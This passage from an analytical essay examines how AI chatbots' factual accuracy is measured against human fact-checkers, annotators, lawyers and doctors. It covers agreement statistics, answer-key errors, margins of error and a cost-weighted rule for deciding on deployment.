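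Several things could make hired checkers agree less than published outlets do. They had to judge whatever they were given, including articles that an outlet might have dropped as uncheckable. They worked alone, without an editor, and could not read each other's verdicts, whereas PolitiFact cited Snopes when it checked a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine.

Agreement was not much better in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Forum AI's test of news chatbots, even though raters judged one claim at a time and had only two verdicts to choose from. Specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims taken from chatbot answers, and were told to say "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39. The project's experts agreed much better about the type of source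 an answer cited (0.83), and even about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

Most of the disagreements concerned how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can find the same governments on record and still disagree about whether they are "most" states. *Decide less, communicate more* describes a similar problem in medicine, where five experts judged five claims using the same research abstracts and agreed poorly even after several rounds of feedback. Five claims is a very small sample, but the experts all had the same evidence, so differences in searching cannot explain their disagreement.

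### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between two checkers gives an estimate of how accurate each one is, if some strong assumptions hold. Suppose every claim is either true or false, each checker is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². With only two verdicts, two wrong answers are always the same wrong answer. So

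*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

and, for checkers who do better than a coin toss, *p* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) ÷ 2. If they agree on 90% of claims, √0.8 is 0.894 and *p* is 94.7%. In 100 claims, both would be right about 89.7 times and both wrong about 0.3 times, and in the other 10 exactly one of them would be wrong.

The assumption that checkers' errors are independent is doubtful. Two checkers may make the same mistake, and so count as agreeing, because they relied on the same faulty government statistic, consulted the same professor or read each other's work. The third column below is calculated as if this happens on 5% of claims and errors are independent on the rest.

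| Agreement | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if 5% of claims have a shared error | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 83.6% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| 98% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 99.0% |

The last column does not assume independence. Whenever two checkers disagree on a true-or-false question, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *A*) ÷ 2. The formula's estimate lies just below this maximum. Agreement does not set a useful minimum, because two checkers who called every claim false would agree 100% of the time, but their accuracy would equal the share of claims that were false.

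This is a reason to distrust the 99% figure that the formula gives for the campaign advertisements. The formula suits the specialists in Wilde and colleagues' study better, because they judged each claim independently. If they called 20% to 30% of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to raw agreement of about 75% to 80%, and each specialist would be correct about 85% to 89% of the time. This estimate still assumes that each claim has one right answer, which is doubtful for a phrase like "most states".

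Using several checkers improves accuracy if their errors are independent. With three checkers who are each right 94.7% of the time, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Some researchers build their answer keys this way. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* used the most common verdict from six professional fact-checkers, who rated each article within a day or two of publication. That verdict would still be wrong if all six made the same error.

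### AI systems scored against fact-checkers

An AI fact-checker's "accuracy" is normally the rate at which it matches human verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-step scale. Models were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures, for each label, how well a model finds the claims PolitiFact gave that label without applying it to others. Standard models without help scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models were hardly better, and web search helped moderately.

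The six-step scale accounts for some of those low scores. A model that answers "Mostly False" where PolitiFact said "False" gets no credit, and the *Post* would often lose marks in the same way. In an earlier test cited by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate when the labels were merged into true and false, but between 10% and 47% accurate on individual labels of the full scale. The 2025 study has no human baseline, such as a second fact-checker rating the same claims on PolitiFact's scale.

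The models scored far higher, up to 0.90, when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the collection included the article on the claim being judged. The 0.90 therefore shows that a model can find and repeat a published verdict. That is useful to someone asking about a claim that has already been checked, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a new one.

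To compare AI systems with humans, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts on X that users had asked AI systems to verify. Wack and Warren report that, in the latest results, Grok-3, an older model from xAI, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, a gap that small could easily be chance. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of the study, used 100 posts and found a clearer gap. The Grok bot on X agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, rather than through X, did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers.

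Even a system that was always right would match a fact-checker only as often as the fact-checker was right, so Grok-3's 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers does not by itself show that it performed badly. The raters chose between true, false and uncertain, so any estimate of accuracy has to allow for two wrong verdicts that differ. If errors are independent and split evenly between the two wrong options, the fact-checkers' 59.3% agreement with each other implies that each was right about 75% of the time, and Grok-3 about 73%.

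On true-or-false questions, a system with accuracy *q* agrees with a checker with accuracy *p* at a rate of *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), provided their errors are independent. If checkers agree with each other 90% of the time and are each right 94.7% of the time, a perfect system would score 94.7% against one of them, and a system as accurate as they are would score 90%. A system that scored 92% would be about 97% accurate, which is better than the checkers. A model that searches the web may break the independence assumption by finding the checker's own articles. If it repeated their verdicts, it would score 100% whether or not the checker was right.

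It is also fairly easy to agree with fact-checkers as well as they agree with each other. In Allen and colleagues' study, ordinary Americans rated the same articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average rating of 12 of them correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another, and 8 were enough if they also saw the publisher's name. The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because it compares the crowd's average with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less erratic than a single fact-checker's rating. Similarly, *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that volunteers who write notes on X reached the same verdict as professional fact-checks on 80.2% of the tweets that both had covered.

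Using a second AI system instead of human fact-checkers as the answer key does not solve the problem. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model review a sample of Grok's verdicts. Among the claims it could resolve, it supported 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" verdicts. These figures are well above the 57.9% agreement between Grok-3 and fact-checkers, but the posts and categories differed. Wack and Warren also warn that two models that err in the same direction will seem more accurate than they are.

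When an AI system disagrees with the experts' answer key, the AI system is sometimes right. The AI judge that graded the chatbots in Forum AI's test scored a macro F1 of 0.69 against the final verdicts of Wilde and colleagues' experts. It was stricter than the experts and often marked a claim false when they had accepted it. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 of these disputes and found the judge's verdict correct or defensible in 60% of them. In one, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The 60% includes arguable cases as well as clear mistakes in the key, and the review left out claims that the judge had accepted but the experts had called false.

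The choice of answer key can change a chatbot's published error rate considerably. Forum AI's judge marked 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims false, compared with 0.85% for ChatGPT. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including those the experts shared. Combined with the 60% figure, this implies that the experts had originally agreed with roughly five in eight of the judge's "false" verdicts. If the same proportions held for Claude, its error rate would be about 2.7% by the experts' first verdicts and 3.7% by the senior fact-checker's, not counting any false claims the judge missed.

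## Tests that put the same questions to people and AI

Library desks scored from 34% to 94% in secret tests, largely because some testers asked harder questions than others. We can therefore learn very little from comparing one of those scores with a chatbot's score on different questions. A head-to-head test gives people and AI systems the same questions and scores both by the same rules, so neither side is scored on a harder set than the other.

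Even when people and AI answer the same questions, the comparison can be unfair. The testers may pick questions that happen to suit one side, or give people less time or poorer tools. A scoring rule that rewards completeness favours whoever writes more. The human sample is also usually small, often a few annotators or the staff of a single firm, who may perform better or worse than the group they represent.

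### Human scores on factual benchmarks

Many benchmarks have no human score. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks, mostly of questions about images, and found a human baseline in only 49. Only one of those 49 stated how much time the people had. Benchmarks of factual knowledge describe the conditions of human testing somewhat better, but their human scores still need to be interpreted carefully.

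SimpleQA's human figure comes from its quality check, in which a third annotator scored 94.4%. Wei and colleagues call the annotators "AI trainers" and report nothing about their education or knowledge of the subjects. They collected the third annotator's answers to check the answer key, so the score measures agreement with the key as well as ability. Only 1.3% of the answers were clearly the annotator's own mistakes. The true error rate could be higher, because an answer that repeated an error in the key would have counted as correct.

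SimpleQA has no score for people answering from memory, as the models had to. People would presumably score very low, since the questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

Models have improved a good deal on such questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, the corrected set of 1,000 questions, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores still can't be fairly compared with the annotator's 94.4%, because the questions and conditions both differ.

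The wording of the instructions can change a model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, independently runs the benchmark of Haas and colleagues. When its prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a note that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. A human baseline for the new version would need to come from people who had read the same note.

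BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI, comes closer to a fair comparison because both people and AI may search the web. Its answers are hard to find but easy to check. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers recruited annotators to attempt BrowseComp questions using only web search, and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The annotators solved 30%, while GPT-5.4 solved 72.1% in the same paper. Newer models score higher. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

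Some of that lead comes from memory. When the *LiveBrowseComp* researchers removed the search tools, one model still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. They then had people write 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, while the annotators scored 31%, about the same as on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4's lead over people shrank from 42 percentage points to 12, and three of the 11 models tested did worse than the annotators.

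A correct answer from memory is just as useful to the person who asked as one found by searching. But BrowseComp would greatly overstate how well a model handles last month's news or a rule that changed in the spring.

The researchers also selected the new questions to be hard for people, dropping any that at least one of three annotators solved within 30 minutes. SimpleQA's selection was instead biased against models.

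A Korean test shows how much this kind of selection can matter. In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave 60 questions to four native Korean speakers, with one person attempting each question. One question in the full set asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in a certain poet's tenth collection, and identifies the poet only through an exam question from June 2018. Participants had 30 minutes per question and could use any search engine but no AI assistant. They answered 9 questions correctly (15%) and 7 incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44. GPT-5.5 got 26 right (43%) with up to ten searches per question.

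People wrote half of the 60 questions, and an AI agent wrote the other half. The researchers kept the AI-written questions only if two smaller models failed them.

| Questions | People | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (30) | 3% | 50% |
| Written by AI and kept because two models failed (30) | 27% | 37% |
| All 60 | 15% | 43% |

GPT-5.5 led by 47 points on the first half and by 10 on the second. Lee, Yoon and colleagues warn that 30 questions are too few to rank the two halves by difficulty for people, and the halves also differ in subject. Still, both gaps came from the same people and the same model, so the result of comparing people with AI depends on how the testers chose the questions.

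The people's low score also comes mostly from non-answers. They were right on 9 of the 16 questions they answered, and gave wrong answers to only 12% of all the questions. The comparison does not divide GPT-5.5's 34 failures into wrong answers and non-answers, so it can't show whether the people or GPT-5.5 would have misled a user more often. Some of the people's 44 unsuccessful searches, which took 22 hours in total, would presumably have succeeded with a longer time limit.

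| Test | People and conditions | People | Model and conditions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Annotators with the web | 94.4% | o1-preview, from memory | 42.7% |
| BrowseComp | Annotators, at least two hours before giving up | 30% | GPT-5.4, with search | 72.1% |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | The same | 31% | GPT-5.4, with search | 43.2% |
| Lee, Yoon and colleagues | Four Korean speakers, 30 minutes | 15% | GPT-5.5, ten searches | 43.3% |

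The people in all four rows were annotators or ordinary speakers of the language. None of them answers such questions for a living, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a reference librarian would do.

### Lawyers and legal research tools

*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared AI tools with people who answer this kind of question professionally. Large law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, along with reference answers and sources. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. Vals AI later dropped one of the 200 because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

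A US law firm provided lawyers experienced in legal research. They had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any research tool that did not rely on generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, answered the same questions with the same instructions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told who had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

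The overall score weighted accuracy at 50%, the quality of the cited sources at 40% and presentation at 10%. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialised products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) also reported that the AI products outperformed the lawyers.

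Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 marks for accuracy. These accuracy figures are the average mark divided by three, not the share of questions answered correctly. An answer that reached the right conclusion but had minor errors or omissions earned 2, so a lawyer could reach the right conclusion on every question and still score 67%.

Vals AI found that the lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall than the AI products. On accuracy, a zero meant that the answer was substantively incorrect or missing. The lawyers lost marks mainly because they wrote short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. On the question about the Federal Trade Commission, for example, they gave the basic rule and one court decision but did not explain the exceptions. They scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%.

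The lawyers may therefore have had both the lower accuracy score and the lower rate of failed answers. Medicare counsellors similarly lost marks for completeness. Some of the AI products' zero scores were also for non-answers. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned nothing on four questions and Midpage returned nothing on three. On eight questions each, ChatGPT and Midpage reported that they could not find the right documents.

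On other questions the AI products misunderstood the user. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers realised it was about securities and got full marks. Some of the AI products took it to be about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. The lawyers led on four of the ten types of question, so a test with a different mix could have narrowed or reversed the gap.

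Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by an average of 9 points. Those figures would give the AI products an average lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the overall scores put them only 5 to 9 points ahead. Perhaps the 31-point figure covers only some of the products or questions. Until someone explains the difference, the overall scores are safer to quote.

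The choice of products probably favoured the AI side. Vals AI allowed any vendor to withdraw its product before publication, and does not mention giving the law firm the same right. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* complained that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI also disclosed a commercial relationship with at least one of the participating vendors. The four products may therefore not represent legal AI in general, although none of this affects the marks that blind graders gave to a particular answer. The lawyers may not represent their profession either, since they all came from one firm, and the report does not give their number.

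The test barred generative AI, so it measured lawyers working without a tool that many of them could now use. Kulveit and colleagues would rather test people and AI together. They cite research in which a more accurate AI made the team less effective because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

### When a seven-point lead may be chance

The least accurate AI product in the legal test led the lawyers by 7 points, 78% to 71%. Suppose for simplicity that these were shares of correct answers, with 200 questions on each side. The standard error of the difference is

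√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 200) = 0.043

or 4.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8.5 points, so the true difference could lie anywhere from 1.5 points in the lawyers' favour to 15.5 points in the AI's. The 7-point lead may be chance. About 300 questions per side would bring the margin down to 7 points.

That formula treats the two sides as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A head-to-head test can be more precise, because only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong help show which is more accurate. Suppose the AI alone was right on 20 of the 200 questions and the lawyers alone on 6. The AI still leads by 14 questions, or 7 points, but the margin of error falls to about 4.9 points, so chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the lead. If the AI alone was right on 45 and the lawyers alone on 31, the lead is the same but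 the margin is back at about 8.5 points.

Researchers should therefore publish the result for each question as well as the two totals. Without those results, readers have to use the wider margin. That margin is somewhat too cautious for the legal test, because partial marks vary less than right-or-wrong scores. Alexi's 9-point lead on accuracy exceeds even the wider margin of 8.4 points for those two scores, so the choice of questions probably does not explain it.

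Neither margin accounts for the choice of people. If lawyers from another firm would have scored 76%, adding more questions would only measure the first firm's lawyers more precisely. The same applies to the four Korean speakers, who each answered about 15 questions. To estimate how much people differ, the testers need more people, and they need several of them to answer some of the same questions.

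Asking more questions does not reduce the effect of errors in the answer key. If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect answerer will contradict it on 6 of 200 questions and score 97%. This has little effect on a comparison if both sides lose the same marks. But if a model has learned the same six errors and an equally knowledgeable lawyer has not, the model gets 100% and the lawyer 97%. Those 3 points would account for almost half of a 7-point lead.

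Many answer keys contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, contain errors. In the sample it checked, more than 10% of the professional law questions and more than 20% of the college chemistry questions were faulty. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of common misconceptions, researchers had an outside validator judge 100 pairs of answers from the key. They used those judgments and a human participant's answers to estimate that people would disagree with the key on 2% to 6% of questions. They concluded that very small gaps between models might reflect only that disagreement.

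Graders can also reduce the damage from a flawed answer key by using it as a guide. Vals AI let its graders depart from a reference answer that was incomplete or had minor errors, so that a better answer would not lose marks. This works only if graders know the subject well enough to notice the flaws, and it makes the score depend more on their judgment.

### Medical comparisons

Early head-to-head tests in medicine gave conflicting results, partly because they used very different doctors as the baseline. In *Urology consultants versus large language models*, Eckrich, Ellinger and colleagues (2024) put 45 questions based on clinical cases to four hospital specialists and three chatbots that are long out of date. The specialists rated one another's answers and the chatbots' on a six-point scale, and marked any answer that might harm a patient.

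| Source | Average rating for medical adequacy | Ratings of "possible hazard" |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 5.7 | 0.56% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 5.2 | 2.78% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 4.7 | 8.33% |
| Bard | 4.2 | 18.89% |

The hazard rates for the specialists and ChatGPT 4 are based on very few cases. The specialists' answers received 540 ratings and ChatGPT 4's received 180, so the percentages correspond to 3 and 5 warnings, respectively. Bard's answers received 34 warnings, so the gap between Bard and the specialists is much more reliable.

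A worse weakness was that the grading was not effectively blind. The four specialists, who were also authors of the study, weren't told who had written each answer, but they correctly guessed whether it came from a specialist or a chatbot about 98% of the time. Length alone would have been enough to identify most answers, since the specialists typically wrote about 360 characters and ChatGPT 4 about 2,600. The legal test may have the same problem, because the lawyers' answers were also noticeably shorter. Since removing names isn't enough to make grading blind, testers could set a length limit for both sides or have an editor rewrite all the answers in one style, though editing might add or hide errors.

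Eckrich and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Ayers and others, which used patients' questions from a public internet forum and the replies doctors had posted there. In the earlier study, health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. A specialist taking part in a study of specialists has more reason to write a thorough answer than a doctor replying to a stranger online. Both groups were qualified doctors, but only the specialists in Eckrich's study outperformed a chatbot. The questions and grading also differed, so effort can't explain the whole reversal, but it is a good reason to distrust a baseline described only as "physicians".

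A third study, *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?* (Langston, Charness and Boot, 2023), used the people who ask the questions as its baseline. It tested four digital assistants on Medicare terms and rules and compared them with a large representative sample of people enrolled in Medicare. ChatGPT 4 and Bard did significantly better than the enrollees on both terms and rules. Google Assistant did significantly worse on both, and Alexa did worse on terms.

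That comparison shows whether an assistant knows more than its typical user. This is a low standard for an advice service, since people call a helpline because they don't know the answer. The test calls to 1-800-MEDICARE and the visits to benefits counsellors provide figures for professionals, but they used different questions. Nobody in these studies asked enrollees, helpline staff and chatbots the same set of Medicare questions, although the auditors' call scripts would have worked well for this.

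### Audits without a human arm

Many widely reported studies of chatbots test no people, including one published in the journal *BMJ Open*. According to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, an article from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025 about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% of them problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

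The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes the 49.6% a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer. The researchers acknowledged that the method may have overestimated the problem. Open-ended prompts, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

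Without a human arm, the study also can't show whether chatbots handle leading questions worse than people do. A pharmacist or gym trainer asked a question with a false assumption may correct the assumption or go along with it. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. People might well show the same pattern, because expert advice on diet and training is less settled. The chatbots' results would look alarming if dietitians gave problematic answers to the same nutrition questions 10% of the time, but much less so if they did 45% of the time.

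An audit like this is still useful on its own. It can reveal faults that would be unacceptable however often people make errors, such as invented references, and CIDRAP reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The chatbots also refused only two of the 250 questions, far fewer than library staff or benefits counsellors would leave unanswered. An audit can also compare chatbots with one another or track one over time. But a headline can't use the error rate alone to judge whether people should use chatbots, because that depends on how good people's other sources are.

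Announcements of new models also lack a human baseline. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra list scores of 63.4% for the new model and 60.5% for its predecessor on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinical questions. The tables compare six models but include no scores for doctors.

### What a report should say about its human baseline

McCaslin and colleagues cite *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Wei and others, for the complaint that developers describe a model as "above human average" without defining the expertise of the humans. This matters because the human averages in this section come from groups as different as four Korean speakers, one firm's lawyers and a representative sample of Medicare enrollees, and a model could easily score above one average and below another.

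A human baseline is rigorous if it tests enough suitable people, who try hard under conditions comparable to the model's, and transparent if its report gives readers the details they need to judge that rigour. Transparency takes less work than rigour and makes some weak baselines usable. The Korean test used only four people, but its report gives the time limit, the permitted tools and the number of non-answers. Readers can therefore see that the 15% is a score for half an hour of searching and does not mean that people get 85% of such questions wrong.

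Under STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, a report that uses a human baseline should describe the people tested, give their scores, explain how their test differed from the model's, and say how the testers got them to do their best. If people graded the answers, the report should also state how much the graders agreed. A report without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible and offer another point of comparison.

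Following that last rule would have improved the *BMJ Open* study with little extra work. The study could have compared the chatbots' answers with the first results of a web search or the advice on a public health website. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of the standard's points apply beyond chemistry and biology. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could satisfy every item with a poor baseline, as long as it described the baseline honestly.

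The legal study in this section would pass on recruitment, tools and grading. It would fail on the number of lawyers and on agreement between graders, even though at least two people graded every answer and Vals AI must have had the data.

### Ordinary adults or experts

The checklist doesn't specify which people to test. Burnell and colleagues propose sampling adults with an upper secondary education. This education requirement is a compromise between two somewhat conflicting aims. They want to capture the full range of human ability, which requires a broad sample. They also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which require knowledge that people usually develop in adulthood and through formal education.

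The proposal suits its purpose of measuring progress towards a system with all the general mental abilities of a person, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Almost every adult uses these abilities, so a broad sample produces a wide spread of scores, and it makes sense to say that a system does better than 80% of people. Burnell and colleagues write that tests of general abilities are no substitute for evaluating a system on the work it will do.

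On specialised factual questions, a representative sample of people answering from memory would score close to zero. Hardly anyone outside the field knows how the Federal Trade Commission treats trade associations, for example. Nearly any model would beat that baseline, so it would not help separate good models from bad ones. If the participants could search the web, their scores would rise, but the test would then mainly measure how well they search and how long they are willing to continue.

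The case for comparing AI with experts is that they set a standard worth meeting. They know which exceptions matter, and they can recognise what a badly worded question is about, as the lawyers did with the "sponsor" in California. Where a wrong answer could harm someone's finances or health, an AI that beats the general public is not very reassuring, because people would normally ask a professional.

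Experts also have drawbacks as a baseline. They are expensive, so samples are small and margins of error are wide, as in STREAM's example of 15 specialists. A urologist is not an expert on vaccines, so a question set that covers many fields would need a different panel for each. In a small field, the people qualified to answer may be the same ones who write the answer key or grade the replies, as in the urology study.

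The better baseline for factual accuracy is usually people who answer the same kind of question in their work, because a claim that AI "outperforms lawyers" can only be tested by comparing AI with lawyers. A sample of ordinary adults is a useful addition when the questions cover things most people need to know, such as how to enrol in Medicare. Their results show how much a user could gain from asking just anyone. Testing both groups on the same questions would cost little more than testing the experts alone, because experts are most of the expense.

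## Which baseline should decide whether an AI service is deployed

A head-to-head test can show that an AI system is nine points ahead of a firm's lawyers or ten points behind them, but the score is rarely enough to decide how good the system must be before the public uses it. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they used benchmarks. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one.

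### Four positions

A deployment rule could require an AI service to match the average practitioner, match an expert, beat the available alternative, or meet a fixed standard regardless of how well people perform.

The argument for using the average practitioner as the baseline is that an organisation should not demand more of a chatbot than of the staff who already do the job. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes a similar standard. American courts often judge conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and Rane wants developers to build and stress-test models with that standard in mind. But a reasonable person is not quite the same as an average one. In 2004, 79% of the answers 1-800-MEDICARE staff gave about the $600 drug credit were wrong, although their scripts contained the information they needed to answer correctly. The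 average can also be very low. Auditors found that Canada's tax helpline answered 17% of questions about individual taxes correctly, so a chatbot that got one in five right would beat it.

Few authors argue that every service should match an expert, but medical researchers often compare AI with experts. In *Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents*, two assessors scored answers to questions from a hospital's treatment planning conference without knowing who had written them. Faculty averaged 4.75, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 4.10, and residents (doctors in training) 3.50 after doing research and 2.87 without it. Few patients can ask a pathology professor a question, however, so withholding a system until it matches one may leave them with something worse than the system.

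Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, proposes in *The Best Available Human Standard* (One Useful Thing) comparing the best AI a person can use with the best human actually able to help that person at the time. For many people, he writes, that human "is nobody". Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, likewise compare the decisions people make using AI with those they would have made without it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a checklist on whether a team tested its system against the status quo and against simple alternatives without AI.

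The choice between these baselines can change whether a system should be deployed. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, nurses correctly answered 192 of 195 real questions from clients. The best of three chatbots got 85% of those 192 right, and the worst got 65%. The nurses are the better source for anyone who can reach them, but the best chatbot may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise ask nobody, depending on how much harm the other 15% of its answers do.

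Using the available alternative as the baseline can set a very low standard. Where people have no other source, a fairly bad service may pass. Mollick himself thought in 2023 that AI could not yet provide education, health care or mental health care well or safely, though many people had no expert to turn to in these areas. An organisation can also lower the standard its AI service must meet by letting its existing service get worse. If a tax agency lets its phone queues grow, for example, a poor chatbot looks better by comparison.

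*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard depends on what AI systems can do, not on what people achieve, so it would rise as AI improved. It is stricter than the law for people, which often punishes a falsehood only if the speaker meant to deceive or somebody suffered harm.

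They have two main reasons for holding AI to a higher standard. The first is that the pressures that keep people truthful work less well on AI, because a chatbot need not care about its reputation and a company that automates its lies needs no employees who might expose it. The second is that high standards should be easier to enforce for AI. It may eventually make fewer mistakes than human experts, and developers can record every statement a system makes and check it automatically, which is more surveillance than most people would accept for a human adviser. Automated checking has become cheap since 2021, but it is not yet reliable enough to settle disputes, as the disagreements between Forum AI's automatic judge and its human experts showed.

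Evans and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. Political interests might capture whoever decides what is true, and the standard would be harder for some speakers to meet than for others. A car maker can easily verify a vehicle's fuel consumption, but a public health agency would have taken a risk by having its AI tell people in mid-2020 that Covid was airborne.

A more basic problem is that a fixed standard can block a service that is better than what people already have. In 2004, GAO found that staff at 1-800-MEDICARE answered 29% of calls inaccurately. A limit of 5% wrong answers would exclude an AI that got 10% wrong, even if its users would otherwise call a helpline like that one. Such a limit also doesn't ensure that a service is useful, since a chatbot that declined every question would meet it.

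The best starting baseline seems to be whatever users would rely on without the AI service, because that comparison measures how deployment would change things for them. The organisation should also compare the AI with the human service it could run for the same money. Otherwise, neglecting its phone lines would make it easier for its chatbot to pass. It also has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

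### A decision rule

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −*w*. The weight *w* is the number of correct answers an organisation would give up to avoid one wrong answer. Of 100 questions, the staff answer 60 correctly and 5 wrongly and leave 35 without an answer. The AI answers 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. The AI is better if

85 − 15*w* > 60 − 5*w*

which simplifies to 25 > 10*w*, or *w* < 2.5. The AI gives 25 more correct answers and 10 more wrong ones, so each extra wrong answer buys two and a half extra correct ones.

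| *w* | Staff | AI | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 85 | AI |
| 1 | 55 | 70 | AI |
| 2.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | Equal |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | Staff |
| 10 | 10 | −65 | Staff |

A plain accuracy score sets *w* at 0, and Jackson and colleagues' index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, sets it at 1. The AI scores higher under both. A weight of 1 may be reasonable for a question about where to find a form, but it is much too low for a question about whether Medicare will pay for a wheelchair, where a wrong answer can cost the caller over $1,000.

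At a weight of 4, the AI scores 25, which is lower than the staff's score but higher than the 0 for having no source. Its score stays above 0 until *w* reaches about 5.7. So for weights between 2.5 and 5.7, the organisation should keep its staff for people who can reach them and offer the AI only to those who can't, for example at night.

The same calculation works with measured baselines. With failed calls included, the Medicare counsellors fully answered about 19% of questions by phone and got 4% wrong. If this AI had faced the same questions and incomplete answers counted as 0, it would be better than phoning a counsellor for any *w* below 6. It would beat the 1-800-MEDICARE staff of 2004 at any *w*, because they gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the AI.

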